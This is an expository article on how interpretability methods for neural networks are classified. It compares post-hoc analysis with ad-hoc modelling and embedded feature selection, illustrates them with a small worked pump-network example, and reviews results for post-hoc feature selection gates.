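# Classifying interpretability methods for deep networks: ad-hoc modelling, embedded feature importance and model renovation

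## Feature importance and the two vocabularies for sorting methods

Interpretability methods for deep networks help people understand how a neural network arrives at its outputs. They may produce a heat map over an image, a score for each input variable or a simpler stand-in model. Some examine a network after training, while others change the network or its training to make the resulting model easier to interpret. Researchers sort these methods into classes because they expect a method's class to predict whether the model needs retraining, how much accuracy it may lose, and how far a user can trust the explanation to match what the model computes.

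Two vocabularies for sorting methods are in common use. One comes from interpretability research and separates post-hoc explanation from interpretability that a designer builds in. The other comes from feature selection, the older study of which input variables a model needs, and separates filter, wrapper and embedded methods. Both are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work through by hand.

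### A network with three inputs

A feedforward network is a function made of layers of simple units called neurons. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes each neuron's computation in two steps. The neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, then passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call both "weights", as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes.

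Imagine a pump with two vibration sensors bolted side by side, which always give the same reading, and a thermometer. Call the vibration readings x₁ and x₂ and the temperature x₃, and let each be 0 (low) or 1 (high). The wear on the pump, y, is twice the vibration plus the temperature. Four cases occur equally often: the readings (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), with wear of 0, 1, 2 and 3. This network predicts all four correctly:

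h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₃),  ŷ = h₁ + h₂

Training is the search for such weights. It needs a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Here the loss is the average of (ŷ − y)². An optimiser starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. The pump network has a loss of 0, but so does a network whose first neuron computes max(0, 2x₁) and does not use the second sensor. This gives some reason to doubt that a weight measures importance.

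A regularisation term is added to the loss to make training favour some solutions over others. The two most common ones penalise large weights. L1 adds λ·Σ|w|, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 adds λ·Σw², the sum of their squares, where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) on the two sensors both have an L1 penalty of 2, but their L2 penalties are 2 and 4, so L2 favours spreading the weight across both sensors.

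L1 nevertheless sets weights to exactly zero, which L2 usually does not. Suppose that the loss, as a function of a single weight w, is (w − 0.3)², so that training without a penalty would settle at 0.3. With λ = 1, the L2 penalty moves the minimum to 0.15, while L1 moves it to 0. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Sparsity and L1 regularization*, explain this by the slopes at zero. Raising the weight from zero lowers the loss at a rate of 0.6 per unit but increases the L1 penalty at a rate of 1 per unit, so the total rises and the minimum stays at zero. The L2 penalty has zero slope there, so even a slight gain in fit moves the weight away from zero.

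A weight that would be 2 without a penalty becomes 1 under L2 and 1.5 under L1. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) describes the general pattern for linear models with uncorrelated inputs. L2 scales every coefficient by the same factor, whereas L1 reduces each coefficient's magnitude by a constant, stopping at zero.

The contrast between L1 and L2 penalties is less clear inside a deep network. A ReLU neuron with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight v contributes their product. Among all pairs with the same product, the L2 penalty ½(v² + w²) is smallest when |v| = |w|, where it equals |vw|, an L1 penalty on the product. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) generalises this to whole layers and concludes that L2 can also favour networks with few active connections.

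Setting many weights to zero does not guarantee a readable network either. In an experiment in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), the strongest L1 penalty left about 80% of the feed-forward weights at zero, but the remaining connections were still broad and overlapping and did not recover the structured wiring that the researchers had imposed in a comparison condition. Test accuracy was higher than without the penalty. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, however, insisting on sparsity often makes predictions worse, so sparsity can evidently raise or lower accuracy.

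### What "important" can mean

Feature importance is a number that measures how much an input variable matters to a model, and local importance measures this for a single prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define a local attribution as a list of numbers, one per input, that divides the credit for a single prediction among the inputs. For the readings (1, 1, 0), the pump network predicts 2. Compared with a pump whose readings are all zero, the two vibration sensors get a credit of 1 each and the temperature gets 0. Compared with a pump whose readings are all at the average of 0.5, for which the network predicts 1.5, the vibration sensors get 0.5 each and the temperature gets −0.5, because a below-average temperature lowers the prediction. Both attributions are correct, since each adds up to the difference between the two predictions being compared.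 Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Global importance concerns a whole dataset. Many global scores are averages of local ones, as *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, prefer to define importance as predictive power, meaning how much the loss falls when the model has the feature. This is a different quantity from how far the output moves when the feature changes, as the pump example shows. The last three rows of the table follow definitions in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which calls them conditional, marginal and Shapley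 importance.

| Measure | x₁ (vibration) | x₂ (vibration) | x₃ (temperature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output when the input goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in loss when the input's values are shuffled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise in loss after retraining without the input | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fall in loss from using the input alone, against a constant guess | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average fall in loss over every order of adding the inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

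The three inputs are equally important when importance is judged by the output. When it is judged by retraining, each vibration sensor appears unimportant because the other supplies the same reading. Yet retraining without both vibration sensors raises the loss by 1, four times the increase from removing the thermometer. Covert and colleagues observe more generally that when two useful features are perfectly correlated, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

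The shuffling in the second row is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001 and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) critiques. The analyst shuffles one column of the data without retraining the model and records how much worse the predictions become. For the pump, shuffling x₁ creates cases that never occur in the data, where one sensor reads high and its neighbour low. The score therefore depends partly on how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

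Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give a sharper example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. A model computes x₁ − x₂, where the two inputs are always equal and unrelated to the target, so it always outputs 0. If the inputs and target have variance 1, the model's loss is 1, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 3. Permutation importance is therefore 2 for a feature that carries no information about the target. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for computing such scores, describes them as measuring a model's reliance on a feature under a particular intervention, not statistical dependence in general.

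The disagreement also appears on real data. Ewald and colleagues trained one model on 731 days of bicycle rentals and found that shuffling and retraining ranked temperature, season, humidity and the date differently. Varma (2020), in *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, ranked the inputs of small feedforward networks by the average gradient of the output with respect to each input, and again by permutation importance. Varma then retrained the networks on only the top or bottom tenth of each ranking. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the top tenth of the pixels gave accuracies of 88.0% for the gradient ranking and 89.3% for permutation, while the bottom tenth gave 15.3% and 86.7% respectively. The pixels ranked lowest by permutation importance were therefore nearly as useful as those ranked highest, which Varma attributes to correlated pixels sharing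 importance.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

The first vocabulary owes much to Lipton (2016), who argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that authors were using "interpretable" to mean several different things, and separated two of them. Transparency is an understanding of a model's mechanism. Post-hoc explanation extracts useful information from a trained model, often without revealing its mechanism.

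Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if, for instance, there is a proof that it will reach a unique solution. The pump network is clearly simulatable, but it is less decomposable than it looks, because if one sensor is removed, the weight on the other must double even though the pump hasn't changed. In Lipton's own example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. He also denies that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks, since nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind.

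Post-hoc explanations include text generated by a second model, pictures of what a network has learned, similar past cases, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. These methods leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its predictive performance, but they can mislead. Changing a single pixel may make a saliency map look very different, and tuning explanations until users find them satisfying may produce explanations that are plausible but false.

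Later authors have mostly kept the division but renamed the first half. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls it "interpretability by design"; others write "intrinsic" or "ante-hoc", and Fan and colleagues' 2021 taxonomy uses "ad-hoc modelling". Lipton cautioned that the division is not absolute, and Molnar gives a good reason to agree. Multiplying each coefficient of a linear model by the difference between the input's value and its average gives Shapley values, a standard post-hoc attribution. The second local calculation for the pump did this, with average readings as the reference.

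### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) list the aims of feature selection as better predictions, predictors that need fewer resources, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data. They sort feature selection methods by how they relate to the learning algorithm.

A filter chooses features before training, without regard to the model that will use them. One common filter scores each feature by its mutual information with the target,

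I(X; Y) = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

which is zero when the two are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. In the pump data every input scores 1 bit, because the wear figure fixes all three readings. The filter is fast, but nothing in those scores shows that the second sensor repeats the first. It can also miss features that work only together. If the target is 1 exactly when two independent coin flips differ, each flip has zero mutual information with the target, and the pair determines it completely.

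Wrapper methods train the model repeatedly on different subsets of features and keep the subset that predicts best, treating the learning algorithm as a black box. Three inputs have seven non-empty subsets, and training on each would show that one vibration sensor plus the thermometer is enough to bring the loss to 0. Twenty inputs have more than a million, so in practice the search is partial, typically adding or removing one feature at a time. Kohavi and Sommerfield (1995) reported in *Feature Subset Selection Using the Wrapper Method* that most of their searches with a decision-tree learner took up to about an hour on a workstation of the time, but one on DNA data with 180 features took 29 hours. They also found that a long search can overestimate accuracy. On purely random data with 100 examples, the estimate for the best subset was 26% too high, because among so many subsets some will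 do well by luck.

Embedded methods select features while training a single model. The standard example is Tibshirani's lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, which fits the model and selects features in the same optimisation. On data from men awaiting prostate surgery, with eight candidate predictors of a blood marker, the lasso gave non-zero coefficients to three, and a separate search for the best subset picked the same three. Decision trees are an older example, since a tree chooses a variable at each split as it grows. Random forests combine many trees and so select features in the same way. Guyon and Elisseeff argue that embedded methods are more efficient than wrappers because they do not need to set data aside to compare subsets or train from scratch for each one.

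The term "embedded method" has since broadened. *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning* (Figueroa Barraza, López Droguett and Martins, 2021) counts ridge regression, the L2 counterpart of the lasso, as an embedded method, although Tibshirani had pointed out that ridge sets no coefficient to zero and so discards no features. In this wider usage, an embedded method may rank features without selecting any.

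Figueroa Barraza and colleagues also connect the two vocabularies, stating that embedded methods correspond to ad-hoc modelling. The match makes sense because both take place while the model is learning. The other terms are harder to match. A filter finishes before any model exists, so it can be neither a built-in property of a model nor an explanation of one. Retraining without a feature is more difficult to classify. *Methods Overview* lists it among post-hoc methods while noting that it is related to feature selection. The post-hoc label fits in that the original network is left unchanged, but the method trains a new network for every feature it scores. A method labelled "post-hoc" may therefore still require retraining.

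## How the taxonomy divides ad-hoc modelling

Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, sort the methods they survey into two groups. Post-hoc interpretability analysis explains an existing network, while ad-hoc interpretable modelling builds a network to be interpretable. They divide the post-hoc group into seven classes and the ad-hoc group into two, interpretable representation and model renovation. "Ad-hoc" here means that interpretability is part of the network's design, unlike the everyday sense of something improvised.

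### The seven post-hoc classes

| Class | What the researcher does | Comment by Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feature analysis | Visualises and compares what neurons and layers respond to | Gives qualitative insight but no rigorous understanding |
| Model inspection | Uses an outside algorithm to extract facts about the network's structure and parameters | More trustworthy than feature analysis |
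| Saliency | Finds which parts of an input matter most to a prediction | Some saliency maps hardly depend on the model or the data |
| Proxy | Builds a simpler model that imitates the network | Building the proxy has an extra cost |
| Mathematical or physical analysis | Studies the network within a theoretical framework | May rest on unrealistic assumptions |
| Explaining by case | Presents similar or representative examples | Reveals little about the network's inner workings |
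| Explaining by text | Generates a description in words | Works only if the model has a language module |

The features in "feature analysis" are patterns inside the network, not its input variables. One technique in this class, activation maximisation, creates an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Methods that score input variables mostly come under saliency, which includes gradients, Shapley values and the change in a prediction when one input variable is missing, but some come under proxy. LIME, a widely used proxy method, sets random parts of an input to zero, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients show how much each part contributed to that one prediction.

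Model inspection can look surprisingly like training. In one method that Fan and colleagues describe, researchers multiply each neuron's output by a switch s, which is either 0 or 1, and look for the switches that minimise

d(f(x), f(x; s)) + γ·Σ|s|,

where d measures how far the output moves from the original and γ sets the price of leaving a neuron on. For the readings (1, 1, 0), the pump network's vibration neuron outputs 2 and its temperature neuron outputs 0. If d is the absolute difference and γ is 0.5, leaving both neurons on costs 1, leaving only the vibration neuron on costs 0.5, and turning both off costs 2. The vibration neuron alone is therefore enough to produce this prediction. The method uses an L1 penalty, but it counts as post-hoc because the network's own weights never change.

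Explaining by case includes counterfactuals, which are imaginary inputs close to the real one that would have led to a different output. To find one, a researcher chooses a target output y′ and searches for the input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d is now the total change in the inputs. Suppose that the pump's readings are again (1, 1, 0), the target is a wear of 3, λ is 2, and readings must be 0 or 1. Leaving the readings alone costs 2, because the prediction misses the target by 1. Raising the temperature reading costs only 1 and hits the target exactly, and no other change is cheaper. The explanation is that the predicted wear would have been 3 if the temperature had been high.

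Fan and colleagues, like Lipton, value post-hoc analysis because it leaves predictive performance untouched. The drawback is a loss of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. They argue that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so every post-hoc explanation must be somewhat inaccurate. This argument is convincing for proxies, which imitate the network, but less so for the other classes. A gradient gives the exact rate at which the output changes at one point, and the counterfactual for the pump is exactly right. These explanations leave out most of what the model does, but they are not inaccurate.

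### The two ad-hoc classes

Fan and colleagues use the category "interpretable representation" for methods that add a regularisation term to the loss to steer training towards a solution that people can read more easily. The term may, for example, encourage sparsity or decomposability, which lets people understand a model part by part. It may also encourage monotonicity, which means that raising a particular input always moves the prediction in the same direction. For the pump, monotonicity would guarantee that a higher temperature never lowers the predicted wear. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term restricts how fully the network can be trained for its original task.

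One of the taxonomy's examples is InfoGAN, a version of the generative adversarial network, which learns to turn random numbers into realistic images. Ordinary training doesn't restrict how the network uses those numbers, so changing one may alter many aspects of the image at once. InfoGAN's training also maximises the mutual information between some of the numbers and the images, which makes each of those numbers more likely to control something recognisable. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one number came to control the digit's rotation.

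Not every example fits the stated requirement. In one method, researchers train a varied set of models, ask people to predict what label each model will give, and keep the model for which people answer fastest. As Fan and colleagues describe it, the method selects among trained models without adding a term to any model's loss.

Model renovation covers methods that put more interpretable components into the network. Fan and colleagues mention neurons with a purpose-built activation function, inserted layers with a special function, and modular architectures. The generalised Hamming network is an example that changes the neurons themselves. An ordinary neuron learns its bias, but here the designer fixes the bias at −½(Σw + Σx), half the sum of all the weights and inputs, with a minus sign. Before the activation function, the neuron then computes

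w·x − ½(Σw + Σx) = −½ · (Σw + Σx − 2w·x).

When the weights and inputs are all 0 or 1, the expression in the last brackets is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where the inputs and weights differ. For inputs (1, 1, 0) and weights (1, 0, 1), it is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which matches the two positions where they differ. The neuron is therefore easy to interpret as a measure of how closely the input matches a stored pattern.

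Other renovations act on the whole model. One design restricts the network to the form

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)),

where each h is a concept that the network finds in the input, each θ is the concept's relevance to this prediction, and g combines the products in a simple additive way. Another design joins a set of readable rules to a black-box model. The rules decide the cases they can handle and pass the rest on.

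A small change to the pump network is enough to meet the criteria for both ad-hoc classes. Suppose that a designer places a gate, a trainable number g, in front of each input:

ŷ = max(0, g₁x₁ + g₂x₂) + max(0, g₃x₃).

If training uses the same loss as before, this is model renovation, because only the network has changed. If the designer adds λ(|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃|) to the loss to make the gates easier to read as a short list of useful inputs, the method is also an interpretable representation.

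Fan and colleagues allow for such overlaps, writing that "one method may fall into different classes, depending on how one views it". For example, they place a network that outlines organs in medical scans under interpretable representation. The network has several arms working at different scales, and its loss includes a separate term for each arm. But they place a method that trains a network's intermediate layers on preliminary tasks under model renovation, although it also relies on extra training targets for parts of the network. The post-hoc and ad-hoc categories overlap too, since they discuss under saliency a loss term that penalises sharp gradients during training.

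### Where embedded methods and feature importance fit

This taxonomy has no class called "embedded" or "feature importance". Feature importance is a kind of result that methods from several classes can produce. "Embedded" describes how feature selection relates to training, and Fan and colleagues do not sort methods by whether they select features.

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues connect the two vocabularies in a paper on monitoring machinery health, where they summarise the taxonomy. They say it mainly divides techniques by timing, into those that researchers apply after training and those that modify the model's inner dynamics. They equate embedded methods with ad-hoc modelling, but support this only by describing embedded methods as algorithms with built-in techniques for selecting features.

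Ad-hoc modelling and embedded feature importance correspond in timing, but neither class contains the other. Many ad-hoc methods do not involve feature selection. InfoGAN makes the numbers behind an image easier to interpret, and a Hamming neuron compares patterns, but neither ranks the input variables. Random forests are a standard embedded method, but they fall outside the taxonomy of Fan and colleagues, which covers only neural networks. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that an embedded method is a form of ad-hoc modelling when it scores or selects a neural network's inputs to make the network interpretable.

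Embedded feature importance methods can fall into either ad-hoc class, interpretable representation or model renovation. An L1 penalty on the weights leaving each input changes the loss, which points to interpretable representation. A layer of gates changes the network, which points to model renovation, and gates with a penalty do both. The classification also depends on the designer's purpose. Fan and colleagues note that regularisation in deep learning has traditionally served to prevent overfitting, and a penalty added only for that reason does not meet their requirement for interpretable representation. Identical networks trained with identical losses could therefore be classified differently if their designers added the penalty for different reasons.

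Figueroa Barraza and colleagues also reword the two ad-hoc classes, as interpretable representation "through regularizations" and model renovation "through interpretable parameters". Their definition of the first is close to the original, but their definition of the second is narrower. A gate is an interpretable parameter, since its value is meant to show how much the network uses an input, but a purpose-built activation function or a modular architecture may make a network easier to understand without containing any single parameter that a person could read this way. The narrower definition suits the method they propose, a feature selection layer that learns an importance value for each input.

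### Other names for the same division

Most other schemes have a class close to ad-hoc modelling, but few divide it the same way. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, distinguish passive methods, which start from a trained network, from active methods, which change the network's architecture or training. Their active class thus combines interpretable representation and model renovation. They observe that active methods are most often regularisation terms.

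Zhang and colleagues' scheme has a clearer place for feature importance because it also classifies methods by the type of explanation and by whether the explanation is local or global. Attribution is one type of explanation, and they classify Dual-net as active, global attribution. Dual-net trains two networks together, one to choose a subset of features and the other to make predictions from that subset. The first network can then rank the features. These labels describe an embedded method quite well, although "embedded" is not one of them.

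In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) classify methods mainly by the part of the network they help to explain, such as its weights, neurons or subnetworks, because they think this usually matters more to engineers than when a method is applied. Their secondary division is by timing, with methods called intrinsic if researchers apply them during training and post hoc if they apply them afterwards. Regularisation for sparsity and modular architectures are both intrinsic, so the scheme does not separate methods that change the loss from methods that change the network. It also has no place for most feature importance methods, since the survey covers only the inner structures of networks and leaves out the attribution of predictions to inputs.

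Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, calls built-in methods "ante-hoc" rather than "transparent" because people often take transparency to imply understanding. Someone who can see every weight of a deep network will probably still not understand it.

*Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, a 2025 systematic review by Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues from Italy's National Research Council, contains the closest parallel to Fan and colleagues' two ad-hoc classes. It calls interpretability weak when the interpretable component of a network does not directly help to produce the output, for instance because it acts only through the training loss, and strong when the component contributes directly. The gates in the pump network are strongly interpretable by this definition, since every prediction passes through them.

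The two pairs of terms can still classify the same method differently. If a designer attaches an extra module to a network, uses it to compute a training penalty, and ignores it when making predictions, the added component suggests model renovation, but Di Marino and colleagues would call the result weakly interpretable. They consider whether the component lies on the path from input to output, which is a better guide to faithfulness than whether the designer changed the loss or the network. A component off that path can be readable while the rest of the network computes its predictions in some other way.

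Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, use "self-interpretable" and list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms. They define the term more strictly than these synonyms suggest, requiring that interpretability be built into the network's architecture and that the network produce its explanation together with its prediction. A network whose only special feature is a training penalty would therefore have no obvious place in their scheme, though it could count as ad-hoc modelling.

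One of their classes does accommodate embedded feature selection. It covers networks that compute

f(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)·xᵢ + φ₀,

where αᵢ is the coefficient of feature i, which may vary from one input to the next, and φ₀ is a constant. The methods in this class differ mainly in the constraints they place on the coefficients. Lasso-based methods limit Σ|αᵢ|, attention-based methods require the coefficients to be non-negative and add up to 1, and subset sampling requires exactly K of them to be 1 and the rest 0. Ji and colleagues thus treat a penalty as something that accompanies an architecture, where Fan and colleagues treat the two as alternatives.

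The table below compares these schemes. Its last row adds *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), which treats changes of architecture differently from the others.

| Scheme | Built-in side | Other side | Place of a changed architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Ad-hoc modelling | Post-hoc analysis | Model renovation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Active | Passive | Active, together with changes to training |
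| Räuker and colleagues | Intrinsic | Post hoc | Intrinsic, for example as modularity |
| Speith | Ante-hoc | Post-hoc | "Architecture modification", a label independent of timing |
| Di Marino and colleagues | Ante-hoc | Post-hoc | Strong or weak interpretability, depending on whether the new part helps produce the output |
| Ji and colleagues | Self-interpretable | Post-hoc | Self-interpretable, if the new architecture produces the explanation |
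| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Transparent | Post-hoc | "Architecture modification", under post-hoc |

### Why a new architecture can count as post-hoc

Speith credits Barredo Arrieta and colleagues with the class "architecture modification" and remarks that such changes may make models explainable ante-hoc. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, however, place the class under post-hoc explainability, among the techniques for specific kinds of model, with separate entries for multi-layer, convolutional and recurrent networks. For convolutional networks, it includes changes to layers, combinations of models, attention networks and changes to the loss. Despite its name, the class contains methods that would belong to either of Fan and colleagues' ad-hoc classes.

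This placement is hard to reconcile with Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition of post-hoc techniques, which explain how "an already developed model" makes its predictions. They discuss RETAIN, a recurrent network with two levels of attention that identify which past events influenced a prediction. The attention is part of the network that makes the prediction, so RETAIN does not explain an earlier model. It would be model renovation by Fan and colleagues' criteria.

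The reason is probably how Barredo Arrieta and colleagues draw their main division. On one side they put types of model that people can understand directly, such as linear regression, decision trees and simple rules. They say that a model that does not meet their criteria for transparency needs a separate method to explain it. Deep networks generally fail those criteria, so methods for explaining them count as post-hoc whether or not the method alters the network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do recognise this difference at a lower level, in their discussion of recurrent networks, where they separate studies of what a network has learned from studies that modify its architecture to give insight into its decisions.

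Some methods have a real claim to both labels. A class activation map shows which regions of an image led a network to choose a particular class. The original version requires a global average pooling layer, which reduces each of the last convolutional layer's feature maps to its average before the final layer computes the class scores. Once the network has been trained, the value of the map at position (x, y) for class c is

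Σₖ wₖᶜ · fₖ(x, y),

where fₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖᶜ is its weight for that class. If there are two feature maps with weights of 2 and −1 for "dog", and their values at some position are 3 and 1, the map's value there is 5.

To use class activation mapping, the designer must include a pooling layer before training, but calculates the map afterwards from the trained weights. In their post-hoc section, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe the method as a simple architectural modification. Fan and colleagues also class it as post-hoc, under saliency. Speith's taxonomy can record both facts because it has separate headings for the stage at which a method works and how it functions. A class activation map can be post-hoc by stage and an architecture modification by functioning. RETAIN can have the same functioning but be ante-hoc by stage. Someone who knows only that a method is "post-hoc"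 cannot tell whether it will work on an existing network or needs a modified one.

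## First decision: was the importance learned with the model or after it?

The label "post-hoc" combines several facts about a method that need not go together. Three questions separate them:

- Which parameters did the optimiser update while it was learning the importance scores?
- Does the deployed model compute a different function because of the method?
- Can a user remove the method without making the model worse?

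A typical post-hoc method leaves the network's own parameters and the deployed function unchanged, so the user can remove it without affecting the network. In a typical built-in method, the importance scores are trained together with the rest of the model. The method therefore shapes the model, and the user cannot simply remove it.

### Gradients, the lasso and a probe

At the readings (1, 1, 1), the gradient of the pump network's output with respect to each input is 1. Gradients are post-hoc because computing them updates no parameters, and an engineer who discards the three numbers still has the same network.

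The lasso is just as clearly built in. Suppose an engineer fits a linear model with a constant to the pump data, using the average squared error plus 0.5·Σ|w| as the loss. Without the penalty, the two vibration weights would add up to 2 and the temperature weight would be 1. With it, they fall to 1 and 0, and the model predicts a wear of 2 for the readings (1, 1, 1), when the true wear is 3. Deleting the penalty after training changes nothing because its effect is already in the weights, so the engineer has to refit the model to undo it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists the lasso among intrinsically interpretable models.

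A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from the values in one layer of a network. A probe on the pump network might learn to tell whether the temperature is high from the outputs of the network's two neurons, which it can do from h₂ alone. The optimiser adjusts only the probe, so the network makes the same predictions with or without it. Probing is therefore post-hoc, even though it involves training.

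### Gates in front of a frozen network

Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, learn importance scores for a finished network in a similar way. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues had designed a feature selection layer to train jointly with a network. Suwa and colleagues instead place such a layer in front of a frozen model, one whose parameters they hold fixed. The combined model computes

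ŷ = f(a(w) ⊙ x),

where f is the frozen network, w holds one trainable number per input, a is the ReLU, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each a(wᵢ) is a gate. The optimiser runs the data through the combined model, computes the loss, updates only the gates, and repeats this over several passes through the data. The final size of each gate is the importance of that input.

The gates start at 1, so the frozen network at first receives its inputs unchanged. The jointly trained layer starts its gates at 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, but a frozen network could not adapt to inputs that small. The ReLU prevents negative gates, and an L1 penalty pushes the gates towards zero. The penalty is essential because if the network does not use an input, changing that input's gate does not affect the predictions. Without the penalty, the gate would stay at 1 and the input would look important.

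For the pump network, starting every gate at 1 and minimising the average squared error plus 0.3·(g₁ + g₂ + g₃) gives gates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The two vibration gates end up equal only because they start equal. Setting them to 1.8 and 0 would give the same predictions on the data and the same penalty.

Suwa and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with known informative inputs. In one dataset, the class depended on whether two of the 50 binary inputs differed, a pattern that a filter scoring inputs one at a time cannot detect. The gates, the jointly trained layer and five established post-hoc methods all identified both inputs in every fold, that is, each time the researchers repeated the procedure on a slightly different part of the data. Four of the post-hoc methods trace the output back through the network, and the fifth, Feature Ablation, perturbs the inputs.

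The gates did less well on SynthA, which has 3,000 samples and 100 inputs, 30 of them informative. On average, the 30 highest gates included about 27 of the informative inputs, a score of 0.906. The jointly trained layer found all 30, and the other post-hoc methods scored 0.96 to 0.99. The gates probably missed inputs that the frozen networks were using, since the other post-hoc methods found nearly all the informative inputs in the same networks. Suwa and colleagues suspect that the structure of the dataset hindered the gates. When they put gates in front of TabPFN, a large pre-trained network for tabular data, the gates scored 0.966, the same as Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values.

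They then turned to real data on word counts in emails and gene activity in liver and breast tissue. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Inputs | Samples | Original network | With post-hoc gates | With jointly trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3,000 | 5,172 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| Liver | 22,284 | 48 | 0.800 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
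| Breast | 54,676 | 151 | 0.942 | 0.970 | 0.955 |

The differences are small, and on the liver data they mean very little. Each fold had about five of the 48 samples for testing, so over 15 folds a rise in accuracy from 0.800 to 0.827 amounts to about two more correct predictions out of 75. On SynthA, the scores were about 0.916 with post-hoc gates and 0.954 with the jointly trained layer, both higher than the original network's.

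Stability across folds varied more. The Jaccard index in the next table is the number of top-ranked inputs that two folds share, divided by the number top-ranked in at least one of them.

| Measure of stability | Post-hoc gates | Jointly trained layer | Other post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthA: Jaccard index, top 30 | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.855–0.976 |
| SynthA: correlation of scores | 0.770 | 0.980 | 0.969–0.980 |
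| SynthA: correlation of ranks | 0.759 | 0.805 | 0.750–0.760 |
| Liver: Jaccard index, top 100 | 0.472 | 0.174 | 0.122–0.263 |
| Liver: correlation of scores | 0.832 | 0.454 | 0.666–0.739 |
| Liver: correlation of ranks | 0.090 | 0.017 | 0.599–0.649 |

On the liver data, a Jaccard index of 0.472 means that two folds typically share about 64 of their top 100 genes, compared with at most about 42 for the other methods. The full rankings hardly correlate, though, probably because the penalty leaves thousands of genes with gates near zero, in a mostly random order. A user could rely on the gates for a shortlist of genes but not for a full ranking. On the spam data, all the methods had similar Jaccard indices, from 0.382 to 0.486, and the gates again had a lower rank correlation than the established methods. On the breast data, both kinds of layer were less stable than the established methods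 on every measure. Suwa and colleagues attribute this to the six classes, since a single gate per gene cannot show that the gene matters for only one class.

They also used the scores to scale the data, so that important inputs counted for more in the distance between samples, and measured how well the classes separated on a scale from −1 to 1. On the liver data, post-hoc gates reached 0.666, against 0.574 for the jointly trained layer and 0.199 for the best of the other methods. In the same order, the figures were 0.511, 0.647 and 0.451 on the breast data, and 0.235, 0.234 and 0.209 on the spam data. On SynthA, the gates came last, at 0.115. Good separation shows that the chosen inputs differ between the classes. A filter could establish this without any network, so good separation is weak evidence that the network uses those inputs.

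An erasure test gives more direct evidence about the network. Suwa and colleagues set the top-ranked inputs to zero and ran the original network without its gates. Performance fell sharply once they had erased the top 30 inputs on SynthA or the top 2,000 words on the spam data, and the drop was similar for every method. The spam test is not very demanding, because erasing two thirds of the words at random would probably hurt performance too.

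### Removing the gates or keeping them

Suwa and colleagues call their method "non-invasive" because it does not alter the original network's architecture or parameters, and they note that a user can remove the layer after the analysis. However, they propose keeping the layer for later predictions so that it continues to suppress irrelevant inputs.

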